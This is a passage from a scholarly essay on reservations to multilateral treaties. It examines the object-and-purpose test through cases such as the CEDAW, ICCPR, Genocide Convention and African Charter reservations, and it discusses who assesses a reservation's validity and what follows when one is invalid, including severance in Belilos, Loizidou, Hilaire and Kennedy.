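Article 28 of the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (1979) repeats the test, forbidding reservations incompatible with the Convention's object and purpose. Libya joined in 1989 on condition that the Convention would not conflict with its laws on personal status under Sharia. The Maldives joined in 1993 with a wider reservation, under which it would not apply any provision that it considered contrary to Islamic law or that would require it to change its constitution or laws.

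Finland, Norway and Sweden were among the states that objected. They complained that open-ended references to religious or domestic law left real doubt about what the reserving state had agreed to do.

Both governments later narrowed their reservations and remained parties. According to Gervasi, Libya limited its reservation in 1995 to Article 2 and two paragraphs of Article 16. In 1999 the Maldives limited its reference to Sharia to Article 16, and it kept a constitutional reservation to a provision on voting and public office until 2010. The UN Secretary-General treated Libya's change as a partial withdrawal but the Maldives' as a new reservation, which any party could block by objecting within ninety days. Germany objected, but after the deadline.

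The Maldives' original reservation clearly fails under the 2011 definition. Under it, the state had to end discrimination only where its own law already required this, so it promised almost nothing new. The reservation also does not protect "specific rules" of domestic law. Libya's original reservation is harder to assess, because it is limited to personal status but does not say which rules of Sharia apply.

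The narrower version of Libya's reservation is easier to judge and in one respect looks worse, because its precision makes the conflict with the Convention easier to see. Article 2 contains the central promise to eliminate discrimination against women through law and policy, and it is hard to think of a more essential element. Article 16 covers equality in marriage and family life.

### The American reservation on juvenile offenders

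The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits death sentences for crimes committed by people under eighteen. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it reserved the right under present or future laws to execute anyone except a pregnant woman, and expressly included people who were under eighteen at the time of their crimes.

Eleven European states objected, and some pointed out that the Covenant does not let a state suspend the right to life even in an emergency. The objectors still accepted the United States as a party. In 1995 the Human Rights Committee, the Covenant's treaty body, told the United States that it considered the reservation incompatible with the Covenant's object and purpose, although states dispute how much authority the Committee has to decide this. American states continued to execute juvenile offenders until 2003. The US Supreme Court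 ended the practice in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) by holding it unconstitutional, but the reservation stayed in place.

The objectors had a strong argument about importance. The right to life is an obvious candidate for an essential element, and under guideline 3.1.5.4 its protection in emergencies supports treating it as one. Their argument about damage is less certain. Gervasi quotes the Commission's commentary that a reservation to such a right may be compatible if it affects only "certain limited aspects" of how the state implements it. An American lawyer could say that the reservation met this condition because it concerned one sentencing rule and a small number of offenders, and everybody else kept the full protection of the Covenant.

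Whether one accepts this depends on what "limited" refers to. The reservation probably passes if the word refers to the number of people or situations affected, but probably fails if it refers to the seriousness of the exception, because a state that may execute people for what they did as children has kept a very serious power. The 2011 definition does not make clear which reading is correct. The 1995 finding and the eleven objections show that seriousness matters in practice, but no court that could bind the United States on this point has ruled on it.

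### The Genocide Convention's court clause

Rwanda joined the Genocide Convention in 1975 with a reservation refusing the Court's jurisdiction under Article IX. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over atrocities on Congolese territory. Congo argued that the reservation was invalid, mainly because the ban on genocide is a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart.

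In 2006 the Court held, by fifteen votes to two, that it had no jurisdiction. It agreed that the ban on genocide is peremptory but held that this alone does not give it power to hear a case. It reasoned briefly that the reservation excluded one way of settling disputes and did not affect Rwanda's duties concerning genocide, so it could not conclude that the reservation was incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Court also noted that Congo had not objected to the reservation when Rwanda joined. Five judges who voted with the majority wrote separately that the compatibility of such a reservation was not self-evident and that the Court should revisit the question.

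Orakhelashvili, in *From Rwanda to Sudan* (2025), argues that Article IX of the Genocide Convention is part of the treaty's object and purpose. His best point is that the later conventions on torture and racial discrimination set up other bodies to oversee them and give the International Court of Justice a secondary role, whereas the Genocide Convention relies on the Court alone to resolve disputes. He doubts that states can achieve the Convention's aims unless a court authoritatively interprets what it requires. He counts about sixteen remaining reservations to Article IX and objections from about twelve states, and notes that many other states, including Rwanda, have withdrawn their reservations.

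The objections are evidence that the reservations are controversial, but withdrawals are weaker evidence, because a government may withdraw a lawful reservation that it no longer needs. The Court answered the question of object and purpose in 2006, although in only a few lines, so Orakhelashvili's further claim that it avoided the question goes too far.

The Court faced such a reservation again in 2025. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide against the Masalit people of Darfur through its support for a paramilitary force. The Emirates denied the accusation. They had joined the Convention with a reservation to Article IX, and on 5 May the Court gave effect to it and found that it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. The Court refused to order emergency measures by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven.

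Guideline 3.1.5.7 supports these results, as long as the court clause is not essential to the treaty's reason for being. The Court's distinction between duties and their enforcement is reasonably clear, and governments can plan around it. It also allows a state to promise to prevent genocide but refuse to let the Court decide whether it has kept the promise. The four judges who dissented jointly in 1951 had worried about this.

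### Egypt's reservation on freedom of religion

Egypt's identity documents record a person's religion, and the state recognised only Islam, Christianity and Judaism. Hossam Ezzat and Rania Enayet, who are Baha'is, could not get documents that named their faith. Their case went to the African Commission, which monitors the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Egypt relied on the reservation it had made when ratifying the Charter, under which Article 8, on freedom of conscience and religion, would "be implemented in accordance with the Islamic Law".

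According to Gervasi, no other state had objected to this reservation. But when Mauritania made a very similar reservation to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 2004, Finland, France, Germany, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden called it incompatible, largely because it was vague. The number of objections evidently depends on which states belong to the treaty as well as on what the reservation says.

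The African Charter has no rules on reservations, so the African Commission applied Article 19(c) and then guideline 3.1.5. It reasoned as follows:

1. The reservation was too general to assess as written, but generality alone did not make it incompatible.
2. Egypt's arguments in the case supplied the missing detail. The reservation excluded any duty to recognise religions other than the three.
3. The Charter's object and purpose was the protection and promotion of human and peoples' rights.
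4. The reservation affected one aspect of one right, the freedom to practise a religion that the state does not recognise. This was not essential to the Charter as a whole, unlike the ban on discrimination in Article 2, which applies to every right.
5. The reservation was therefore compatible.

Egypt still lost most of the case. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights held that Egypt had violated the Charter's guarantees of equality and the inner freedom to hold a belief, which the reservation did not cover. Because of the reservation, it found no violation of the freedom to practise a religion outwardly. The discrimination has not ended. *Baha'is In Egypt Denied Marriage, Burial & Legal Personhood*, a Baha'i statement published in Scoop, quotes a later UN human rights report that found it "persistent and systemic".

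Gervasi objects to the second step because Egypt had been explaining its law, not the limits of its reservation, and had no chance to answer the challenge to the reservation's validity. He calls the supposed dialogue a monologue. He also notes that the African Commission had urged Egypt in 2005 to withdraw its reservations, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding that this one was permissible.

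His objection to the fourth step is more serious. If a provision is essential only when it applies to all the other rights, then the Charter's bans on slavery and torture are not essential either. This follows from the contrast the African Commission drew between religious freedom and the ban on discrimination, though the Commission did not say it and surely would not accept it. Gervasi thinks the Commission should have used the guidelines on interdependent duties and on rights that states may not suspend. It might have reached the same result by finding that the reservation affected a limited part of an essential right, without suggesting that religious freedom as a whole was dispensable.

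### Easy and difficult cases

The test works best when a treaty has one main aim and a reservation removes most of the duty that serves it. The Maldives' first reservation, for example, fails whether the purpose of the women's convention is stated broadly or narrowly. Cases about clauses on a court's jurisdiction are also fairly predictable by now, though the results are open to criticism, because the International Court of Justice has repeatedly given effect to reservations to Article IX.

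The test is much harder to apply to narrow exceptions to grave duties. The US reservation on juvenile offenders did limited damage to the Covenant as a whole, but it exposed a few people to execution. Lawyers who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the reservation is compatible with the Covenant's object and purpose.

The test is least reliable for treaties with many aims. If an interpreter states the African Charter's purpose as broadly as the African Commission did, a state can exclude almost any single right without defeating that purpose. The state could then exclude several rights through separate reservations, each compatible when judged alone, and be bound by very little of the treaty. Guideline 3.1.5.6 gives an interpreter some reason to consider the combined effect, but the main definition addresses one reservation at a time.

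## Who decides whether a reservation is compatible

The test often leaves room for disagreement, so much depends on whose opinion counts. The Vienna Convention does not appoint anyone to decide. It lets other states accept a reservation or object to it, but leaves unclear whether their reactions determine if the reservation is compatible or only express their views.

### Two readings of the Convention

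Under the permissibility view, an incompatible reservation is invalid whatever other states say about it. Under the opposability view, a reservation's effect depends only on whether each other state accepts it or objects. (A reservation is "opposable" to a state if the reserving state can rely on it against that state.)

The International Law Commission (2006) quoted two lawyers to illustrate the two views. Derek Bowett wrote that permissibility is a preliminary question of treaty interpretation, unrelated to whether the other parties like the reservation as a matter of policy. José María Ruda supplied the wording for the opposability view, on which Article 19(c) is "a mere doctrinal assertion" that may guide states when they respond to a reservation but does no more.

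Suppose Arvia exempts its chemical plants from the sea treaty's dumping ban and Bermark says nothing for a year. On the opposability view, Bermark's silence is enough for Arvia to rely on the exemption against it. On the permissibility view, the exemption is invalid if it defeats the treaty's purpose, even though Bermark did not object.

Both views remain possible because of a gap between three articles. Article 19(c) bars a state from formulating an incompatible reservation. Article 20 sets out how other states accept reservations and object to them, but does not limit these rules to reservations that Article 19 permits. Article 21 gives effect to a reservation "established" in accordance with Articles 19, 20 and 23 (Article 23 covers procedure). None of the three covers an incompatible reservation that other states accept anyway. In its 2009 commentary, the Commission called this a "normative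 gap" and noted a suspicion that the drafters had left it on purpose.

The drafting history supports both sides. In 1962 the Commission changed the title of a draft article on acceptance and objection from "The validity of reservations" to "The effect of reservations", which suggests that other states' reactions were not meant to determine validity. But the Commission also wrote in its commentary that year that, without a tribunal, the test could usually be applied only through each state's acceptance or rejection. At the Vienna conference, Mexico proposed a provision on what would follow if a court found a reservation incompatible. Under one version, the state would have had to withdraw the reservation or lose the right to be a party, but the Convention contains no such rule.

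The best argument for the opposability view is practical. Most disputes about reservations never reach a court, and if no one has the authority to establish that a reservation is incompatible, each state will act on its own opinion by accepting or objecting. Supporters can also point to the wording of Article 20, which limits tacit acceptance only by allowing the treaty to provide otherwise, so states seem free to accept anything the treaty does not rule out. State practice also supports this view, because states rarely object even to reservations that may well fail the test.

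The text better supports the permissibility view. In the commentary published by the United Nations, the Commission argued that the two articles apply at different stages, with Article 19 governing whether a state may put a reservation forward and Article 20 governing what happens once it has. If only acceptance mattered, an incompatible reservation would have the same effect as a compatible one, and Article 19(c) would have no effect. Treating limb (c) differently from limbs (a) and (b) would also be odd, since the same opening words govern all three. Waldock had told the Vienna conference that a state could not accept a reservation the treaty prohibits, because the parties had ruled out such acceptance when they agreed on the prohibition.

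The International Law Commission (2010) added an argument from Article 41, which bars some of a treaty's parties from agreeing to change it among themselves if the change is incompatible with carrying out the treaty's object and purpose. If two states cannot defeat that purpose between themselves by a signed agreement, it would be strange if one of them could do so by making a reservation that the other ignored.

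The opposability view still fairly describes what happens when no court or committee takes up the question. The disagreement matters in practice mainly when someone with authority reviews a reservation that most states have ignored.

### States deciding together

The parties to a treaty can agree to decide collectively whether a reservation is compatible. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (1965) forbids incompatible reservations and treats a reservation as incompatible if at least two-thirds of the parties object to it. States have ninety days to object after the UN Secretary-General circulates the reservation.

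This two-thirds rule settles the question for every party, which individual objections cannot do. But the threshold is extremely high, and no reservation has ever come close to it. The convention now has more than 180 parties, so more than 120 governments would have to object within three months, and a state that does nothing is in effect counted as accepting the reservation.

The rule can also protect a doubtful reservation. In its case against Rwanda, Congo also relied on the racial discrimination convention, and Rwanda had a reservation to that treaty's clause on the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice too. The Court held in 2006 that this reservation could not be regarded as incompatible, because fewer than two-thirds of the parties had objected to it.

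The committee that monitors the convention at first reached a similar conclusion about its own role. In a 1978 statement, which the United Nations commentary quotes, it said that it had to take reservations into account and that even a unanimous decision by its members against one "could not have any legal effect". It was bolder in 2003, when it told Saudi Arabia that the breadth and vagueness of its general reservation raised concern about compatibility, and encouraged the government to review the reservation with a view to withdrawing it.

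Negotiators can also set the threshold at the other extreme, so that a single objection defeats a reservation. The International Law Commission describes a 1970 European agreement on the crews of road vehicles that works this way. Existing parties have six months to oppose a reservation outside the permitted list. Silence counts as consent under both treaties, so if no party objects in that time, all are taken to have accepted the reservation. If one does object, the reserving state must withdraw the reservation or stay out of the agreement. Members of the European Economic Community used this procedure to obtain a reservation the agreement did not authorise.

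The depositary has very little power to decide. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, refuses a ratification only if it is clear at first sight that the treaty does not authorise the accompanying reservation. Judging compatibility always requires interpretation, so the Secretary-General leaves it to the parties. The Commission recommended only that a depositary who considers a reservation manifestly impermissible should explain the problem to the state that made it.

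### Courts

No one seriously disputes that a court with jurisdiction over a case can assess a reservation. The Commission knew of no treaty that specifically sends disputes about the permissibility of reservations to a court, but a general clause covering disputes about the treaty's interpretation or application is enough. In 1977, for example, arbitrators settling the continental shelf boundary between Britain and France ruled on whether three French reservations were admissible.

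A court usually considers a reservation as a preliminary point, because it must know whether the reservation is valid before it can decide what the state's obligations are. The European Court of Human Rights has struck down reservations this way, as in its *Belilos* judgment against Switzerland. National courts may do the same when a case requires it, and Swiss courts have considered themselves entitled to.

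Unlike an objecting state, a court faces no twelve-month deadline. It might rule on a reservation decades after every government accepted it, and the reserving state may have relied on it all that time. The Commission considered this a more serious danger than two bodies disagreeing. Some writers proposed the same limit for treaty bodies, but the Commission rejected it because these bodies exist to make states comply with the treaty and cannot choose when a case or report will reach them.

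### The Human Rights Committee's claim

The UN Human Rights Committee examines the reports that states must file under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and hears individuals' complaints against states that have accepted a separate protocol. In November 1994 it set out its position on reservations in *General Comment No. 24 (52)*, a formal statement of how it understands the Covenant. According to the comment, 46 of the Covenant's 127 parties had made a total of 150 reservations. Some excluded particular rights, others preserved domestic law in general, and others limited what the Committee could do.

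The Committee argued that objections from other states could not control these reservations, and that it had to judge them itself:

1. The Covenant gives rights to individuals. Apart from one optional procedure, it is not an exchange of promises in which each state answers another's reservation by doing the same in return.
2. States have therefore often seen no legal interest in objecting to each other's reservations.
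3. The objections they do make are occasional. Governments do not always give their grounds and often do not say what legal consequence should follow, so silence is no evidence that a reservation is compatible or incompatible.
4. The Committee cannot examine a report or a complaint without knowing which duties bind the state.
5. It therefore "necessarily falls to the Committee" to determine compatibility, and to do so objectively, by legal principles.

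The third point is convincing, and it is a serious problem for anyone who treats acceptance as proof of compatibility. The fourth also seems right, but it shows only that the Committee must form an opinion to do its work, not that the opinion binds anyone else. A tax adviser also has to decide what the law means before filling in a client's return, but that interpretation isn't binding on a court.

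The UN Human Rights Committee went further, calling it inappropriate for states to judge whether a reservation is compatible. One paragraph earlier in the same document, it had accepted that states' objections might give it some guidance, and the International Law Commission later pointed out the contradiction. The Committee also maintained that a state could not make a reservation denying the Committee's competence to interpret the Covenant. If so, a state cannot use a reservation to escape the Committee's judgement of its other reservations.

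For reservations that fail the test, the Committee favoured severance, which means striking out the invalid reservation while holding the state to the whole treaty. It called this the normal result and gave no separate argument for it. It also advised states to consider the overall effect of a group of reservations, even if each passes the test when judged alone, and not to make so many that they accept only a limited number of human rights duties.

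### The American, British and French replies

Three governments sent written objections in 1995. The United States agreed in its *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1995) that reservations should be specific and open to review, but thought the Committee had gone "much too far". It wrote that the Covenant's drafters could have given the Committee power to issue binding interpretations and had deliberately chosen not to.

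The American government also disagreed with the Committee about the Covenant's purpose. The Committee had written that each of the many articles, and the way they work together, secures the Covenant's objectives. The government objected that this would make any reservation to a substantive right incompatible. It also argued that a main purpose was to attract as many states as possible, which called for a fairly liberal approach to reservations. The first objection is a fair warning, though the Committee did accept that some reservations could be compatible, including to particular parts of the article on fair trials. The second gives wide membership too much weight. Even the majority in 1951, which valued wide membership, refused to let it override the rest of the purpose.

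In its reply, the United States was firmest on severance. It described its reservations, including the one on executing juvenile offenders, as integral parts of its consent, and argued that if any of them proved ineffective, the whole ratification could be void. It also argued that under Articles 20 and 21, a state that objects to a reservation can choose only between applying the rest of the treaty with the reserving state and applying none of it.

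The reaction in the US Senate was harsher. In June 1995 Senator Jesse Helms submitted a bill that would have blocked funding for American reports to the Committee until the Committee revoked the general comment and recognised the American reservations as valid.

The British government's position was closer to the Committee's than the American government's was. In its *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)*, the United Kingdom agreed that the test was objective and that the Committee had to take a view of a reservation when its work required one, but objected to the word "determine". It argued that even if the ordinary rules suited human rights treaties badly, only an amendment to the Covenant could give the Committee a new power. It also argued that a finding could settle a reservation's status only if it bound every party, and that the parties had never agreed to be bound. The government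 distinguished a judicial decision reached after full legal argument from a committee's conclusion reached without a judicial process.

The British government also did not accept that human rights treaties needed special rules. Its best evidence was the 1951 opinion. The International Court of Justice had created the test for a treaty in which the parties had no interests of their own, the same feature the Committee relied on to set the ordinary rules aside. This is a strong reply to the Committee's legal argument, but it does not answer the Committee's factual point that few states object.

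The United Kingdom took the Court's 1951 answer on consequences literally and held that a state whose reservation is fundamentally incompatible with taking part in the treaty has not become a party, unless it withdraws the reservation. The British government was willing to consider a limited severance that removed both the reservation and the treaty provisions it concerned, since this would not bind a state to anything it had refused. It feared that the Committee's version of severance would discourage states from ratifying, because governments could no longer assure their parliaments that a reservation would hold.

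France argued most bluntly that the parties should decide. In its *Observations of States parties under article 40, paragraph 5, of the Covenant* (1995), France wrote that the Committee owed its existence to the treaty and had only the powers the parties had given it. It was therefore for the parties "and for them alone" to decide whether a reservation was compatible, unless the treaty provided otherwise. France also considered some reservations indispensable for reconciling a treaty with a national constitution. It had never joined the Vienna Convention, but still defended the Convention's rules on objections when arguing against the Committee.

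France rejected severance because a reservation is a condition of a state's consent. If the condition is incompatible with the treaty, the consent is invalid and the state cannot be considered a party. This is a severe result for a government that wanted to protect reserving states. A single incompatible reservation would exclude a state from the whole treaty, and the people living there would lose every right the treaty gave them.

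The three replies defend different theories, though they are often grouped together. The British position is a version of the permissibility view, since a reservation can be incompatible even if no party objects. The British government thought that the matter was "ultimately" for the parties, and that it would be surprising if a reservation were incompatible when no party had objected on that ground. France left the decision entirely to the parties but did not say how to resolve disagreements among them. The American government relied on the ordinary process of objection. All three denied that the Committee could bind a state to a provision the state had refused to accept.

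### The Commission's settlement

The International Law Commission was already working on reservations when the dispute began. It published preliminary conclusions in 1997 and completed its Guide in 2011. In the Centre for International Law's text of the Guide, guideline 3.2 names three kinds of decider: the states and organisations that are parties to the treaty, dispute settlement bodies such as courts, and treaty monitoring bodies. Each may assess a reservation "within their respective competences". The remaining guidelines explain how these powers fit together:

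- A treaty body may assess reservations in order to do its job, but its assessment has no greater legal effect than the act that contains it (guideline 3.2.1).
- When states set up a treaty body, they should specify, where appropriate, the nature and limits of its power to assess reservations (3.2.2).
- A state that has made a reservation must give consideration to the treaty body's assessment (3.2.3).
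- A treaty body's power does not displace the powers of the parties or of the courts (3.2.4).
- If a court can issue binding decisions and must assess a reservation to decide a case, that assessment binds the parties to the case (3.2.5).

The first of these guidelines resolves most of the dispute over the general comment. The Human Rights Committee's comments on a state's report are recommendations, so a finding in them that a reservation is incompatible is also a recommendation. The same finding in a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights is binding because the Court's judgments are binding. The Committee was right that it could examine reservations without waiting for states to object, but doing so gave it no new power to bind states.

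The Commission softened one of these rules. Its 2009 draft required reserving states to cooperate with a treaty body and recommended that they give its assessment "full consideration". The final version drops the duty to cooperate and the word "full", but makes consideration compulsory. A government satisfies the guideline if it seriously considers the treaty body's reasons, even if it then rejects them.

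The Commission was clearer about the effect of acceptance. Under guideline 3.3.3, a state's acceptance of an impermissible reservation does not make it permissible. Under guideline 3.4.1, a state may still accept any reservation. Bermark could therefore properly accept Arvia's exemption for its chemical plants, but the exemption would remain invalid if it defeated the sea treaty's purpose.

The Commission's 2010 draft included an exception. A party could ask the depositary to warn all the others about an impermissible reservation, and if none then objected, the reservation would be "deemed permissible". The reasoning was that the parties can always amend their treaty together. The 2011 Guide does not contain this exception. This seems sensible, because under the draft governments could have changed a treaty's essential terms by not responding to a notice. If the parties want the reservation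 to stand, they can still amend the treaty openly.

The Commission adopted the permissibility view of a reservation's validity. But it did not create a body to declare reservations invalid for everyone, and the several assessors it recognised can reach contradictory conclusions. It accepted this risk because it thought too much assessment may be better than none. It expected treaty bodies and courts to take full account of the parties' reactions, and states to take even non-binding findings seriously. This cooperation works when the reserving state is willing to listen.

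### Sixty parties and five objections

Suppose a treaty against torture has sixty parties and a new state, Elmora, joins with a reservation that exempts its security police. Five parties object that the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose but keep the treaty in force between themselves and Elmora. The other fifty-five raise no objection for twelve months.

| Approach | Result |
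|---|---|
| Opposability view | The exemption works against the fifty-five silent states. Against the five objectors, the treaty's duties do not apply to the security police either, because of Article 21(3). |
| Permissibility view | The exemption is almost certainly incompatible and therefore invalid against all sixty. The fifty-five silent states have not cured it. |
| Two-thirds rule, if the treaty contains one | At least forty parties must object (forty-one if Elmora itself counts). With only five objections, the exemption passes. |
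| Court with jurisdiction, in a case brought by one objector | The judges decide for themselves and probably find the exemption invalid. Their ruling binds Elmora and the state that sued. |

Under the opposability view, an objection can achieve little. The five objectors wanted Elmora's police to be covered, but their objection only removes the duty in question from their relations with Elmora, which is what Elmora wanted. Refusing all treaty relations would not have helped them oppose torture either, because Elmora would then have owed them nothing under the treaty.

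If Elmora's reservation had only allowed it to file its annual report two months late, and the same five states had objected, the reservation would almost certainly be compatible under the permissibility view, and a court would probably agree. The result under the two-thirds rule would not change, because there would still be only five objections. Under the opposability view, the result would also depend only on who had objected. Under these last two approaches, what the reservation does matters only to the extent that governments assess it before they respond.

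One of the fifty-five silent states might later take Elmora to court. According to the International Law Commission, a state's silence means at most that the reserving state can rely on the reservation against the silent state, and that the silent state will not object later. Silence does not prevent a court from examining whether the reservation was permissible. It may still count against the state that sues, as Congo's perhaps did in 2006.

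If the torture treaty also had a monitoring committee, the committee could call the exemption incompatible when it examined Elmora's first report. Elmora would have to consider that assessment but would not have to withdraw the reservation because of it. The other parties could cite the assessment, and a court might find it persuasive.

### Why states seldom object

Since reservations to human rights treaties seldom harm other states, governments have little reason of their own to object. A government that objects to Elmora's exemption has to pay for the legal work and risk a diplomatic quarrel, while any benefit goes to people who do not vote in its elections. If it waits for another government to object first, it can share the credit for upholding the treaty without taking the risk.

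The twelve-month limit also often leaves states too little time to object, according to the United Nations commentary. A legal department may have to read reservations to dozens of treaties, consult other ministries and agree on a text, and a small country may have only a few lawyers to do this. Governments that have made broad reservations of their own also have an obvious reason not to criticise others. In 1994 this reason may have applied to more than a third of the Covenant's parties.

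Objecting is harder to justify because it has little effect. If the reserving state remains a party and keeps its exemption, other states may think an objection is worthwhile only as a public statement of principle.

France complained that the Human Rights Committee had assumed, without good reason, that states would not use their right to object with proper care. But a careful government might still stay silent. Governments also seldom state their approval, and the International Law Commission describes express acceptances as "exceedingly rare in practice". Silence can therefore mean that a government approves of the reservation, that it dislikes the reservation but expects no benefit from objecting, or that its officials never read it.

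## What happens when a reservation fails the test

Suppose everyone agrees that Arvia's exemption for its chemical plants is incompatible with the sea treaty's object and purpose. The Vienna Convention does not specify whether Arvia is then a party to the treaty or, if it is, whether its plants have to stop dumping.

*Fifteenth report on reservations to treaties* (Pellet, 2010) traces this silence on invalid reservations through the drafting. The unanimity rule had made a separate rule on them unnecessary. The Commission's 1962 draft dealt with incompatible reservations only where another state objected to them. In 1965 Waldock separated objections from validity, because governments had complained that the draft restricted their right to object, and the new text no longer covered invalid reservations. At the Vienna conference in 1968, the United States proposed barring states from accepting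 a prohibited reservation. Waldock told the delegates that this would only restate a rule already in the draft. The proposal went to the drafting committee and never reappeared, and the records contain no explanation. Even if adopted, it would not have settled the position of the reserving state.

### Three possible results

Few dispute that the reservation itself is void. Italy called the American reservation on juvenile offenders "null and void" in its objection. According to Pellet, even the three governments that criticised the Human Rights Committee in 1995 did not challenge the view that an incompatible reservation has no effect. The disagreement is about the state's consent to the rest of the treaty, and there are three possible results.

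| Result | Can Arvia's plants keep dumping? | Arvia's other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia is not a party | Yes | None |
| Arvia is a party without the provision it reserved against | Yes | All remain |
| Arvia is bound by the whole treaty (severance) | No | All remain |

The International Court of Justice chose the first result in 1951, and France defended it in 1995. A few governments have acted on it. The Republic of China, which ratified the Genocide Convention in 1951, refused to regard eight Soviet-bloc states as parties because of their reservations, and the Netherlands took the same position in 1966 towards a longer list. Most objecting governments do not want this result and declare that the treaty remains in force despite their objection, often without explaining what the reserving state then owes them.

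Belgium did explain, and chose the second result. Egypt, Cambodia and Morocco had made reservations to a paragraph of the convention on diplomatic relations that gives immunities to an embassy's administrative and technical staff. Belgium had called the Egyptian and Cambodian reservations incompatible with the convention's "letter and spirit". In 1975 it declared that the convention was in force with all three states, except for the provisions they had reserved against. Egypt therefore got the exemption it had wanted. Belgium could deny the same immunities to Egyptian staff in Brussels, but it could have done that by accepting the reservation.

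Pellet objects that this treats an invalid reservation just like a valid one and lets it in "through the back door". The British proposal of 1995, to cut out both the reservation and the parts of the treaty it concerned, has the same defect. It could even exempt the reserving state from more than it asked for. If the sea treaty's whole dumping ban is cut out, Arvia's ports and power stations may dump waste too, not just its chemical plants.

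A defender of the second result can cite Article 21(3) of the Vienna Convention, which gives an ordinary objection that effect and makes no express exception for invalid reservations. In 2005 Sweden, speaking for the Nordic countries, answered that the paragraph was written for reservations that Article 19 permits. Sweden's reading seems right, because otherwise a reservation that fails the test would have the same effect on an objecting state as one that passes.

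Sweden and a growing number of mostly European states now ask for severance in their objections. When El Salvador made a reservation to the convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, Sweden declared that the convention applied in full between the two states, without El Salvador benefiting from its reservation. Eight European states used similar wording against Qatar's reservation to the women's convention. The Council of Europe recommended model clauses of this kind to its members in 1999.

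Such an objection cannot produce severance by itself. Pellet argues that neither Sweden nor El Salvador can impose a duty on the other. If El Salvador is bound by the whole convention, it must be because of its own decision to join. Several courts have had to decide whether joining a treaty binds a state even to the provisions it tried to exclude.

### Belilos and Loizidou

A police board in Lausanne fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration, and she complained that no independent court had properly heard her case. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees such a hearing, but Switzerland had attached a declaration to that article when it ratified the Convention in 1974. *Belilos v Switzerland* records that a Swiss court had relied on Switzerland's reservations to hold that an administrative authority deciding a criminal charge did not have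 to hold a public hearing.

The European Court of Human Rights treated Switzerland's declaration as a reservation and tested it against Article 64 of the European Convention (now Article 57). That article forbids reservations "of a general character" and requires a brief statement of the national law concerned. Under *Belilos c/Suisse* (1988), a reservation is general if its wording is too vague or broad for a reader to determine its exact meaning and scope. The Swiss declaration met neither requirement. The Court then kept Switzerland in the Convention in one sentence, observing that Switzerland was bound, and regarded itself as bound, whether or not the declaration was valid. The Swiss government had made this clear in its statements to the Court.

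Two years later, in *Weber v. Switzerland*, the Court struck out another Swiss reservation because Switzerland had not supplied the statement of national law. It then found a violation without discussing consent.

Turkey resisted severance in *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995). It had accepted individual complaints in 1987 and the Court's jurisdiction in 1990, both with territorial limits that would have excluded northern Cyprus, where Titina Loizidou owned land she could not reach. Turkey argued that if the limits were invalid, its acceptances were void too. The Court rejected this in five steps, which Pellet quotes at length:

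1. The European Convention exists to protect individuals, and severance extends that protection to everyone within Turkey's jurisdiction.
2. Turkey must have known that its limits were doubtful. Other states consistently accepted the Court's jurisdiction without such conditions, and several had reacted against Turkey's first declaration before it filed the second.
3. By going ahead, Turkey showed that it was willing to risk losing the limits while its acceptances survived.
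4. What Turkey's representatives said after the dispute began could not undo this.
5. The limits could be removed from the two declarations without damaging the rest of the text.

The third step is the weakest. A government may take a legal risk because it expects to win, but that does not show it would rather be bound without its reservation than stay out of the treaty. The fourth step is easier to defend. Any government facing an adverse ruling has a reason to insist that the invalid reservation was essential, so what it says then is poor evidence of what it wanted when it joined.

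*Belilos* applied the European Convention's article on reservations, and *Loizidou* applied its rules on accepting complaints and the Court's jurisdiction, so neither judgment rests on Article 19(c) alone. In *Loizidou*, Turkey had attached its limits to optional declarations, not to the Convention itself. The two cases show how a court with binding authority can sever an invalid condition under a particular treaty, but they do not establish a rule for treaties in general.

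### Hilaire and Kennedy

Two later cases were brought for prisoners on death row in Trinidad and Tobago. In 1995 a court there sentenced Haniff Hilaire to death for murder, under a law that allowed no other sentence. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights took his case to the Inter-American Court. Trinidad and Tobago had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1991, but only as far as this was consistent with the "relevant sections" of its constitution.

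In *Hilaire v. Trinidad and Tobago* (2001), the government told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that it had attached a condition to its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction because its executive had no power to change the country's law by ratifying a treaty. It argued that if the condition was invalid, it had never accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Inter-American Commission replied that the condition was too vague to have a definite meaning and asked the Court to sever it, as the European Court of Human Rights had done in *Loizidou*.

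The judges held that the condition was incompatible with the object and purpose of the American Convention on Human Rights. They reasoned that it would require them to look first to the national constitution and only second to the Convention. Trinidad and Tobago could not rely on the condition but remained bound by its acceptance of jurisdiction. This case is closer to Article 19(c) than the European cases are, although the condition was again attached to an acceptance of jurisdiction.

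Rawle Kennedy's complaint was a harder test of severance. A court had sentenced him to death for a killing during a robbery, and he complained to the Human Rights Committee under the Optional Protocol, the Covenant's separate treaty on individual complaints. By then the government had a reason to keep death row cases away from the Committee, because a slow complaint could prevent an execution even if the Committee eventually found no violation. The Privy Council in London, the country's highest court of appeal, had held in a Jamaican case that an execution more than five years after sentence would probably be inhuman.

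Trinidad and Tobago asked the Human Rights Committee to promise that it would finish death penalty cases within eight months of registering them. The Committee could not promise this. On 26 May 1998 the government withdrew from the Optional Protocol and rejoined it the same day, with a reservation excluding complaints from prisoners under sentence of death.

In *Rawle Kennedy v. Trinidad and Tobago* (1999), a majority of the Human Rights Committee held that the reservation was incompatible with the Protocol's object and purpose because it singled out one group for less protection than everyone else. The majority concluded from this, without further explanation, that the Committee could hear Kennedy's complaint.

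Four of the thirteen members (Nisuke Ando, Prafullachandra Bhagwati, Eckart Klein and David Kretzmer) dissented because they thought the reservation was valid. A state may refuse the complaints procedure altogether, so they saw no reason why it could not accept the procedure for only some situations, unless it excluded the others on a ground such as race or religion. They also saw an objective reason to treat death row complaints differently, because merely filing one could stop an execution.

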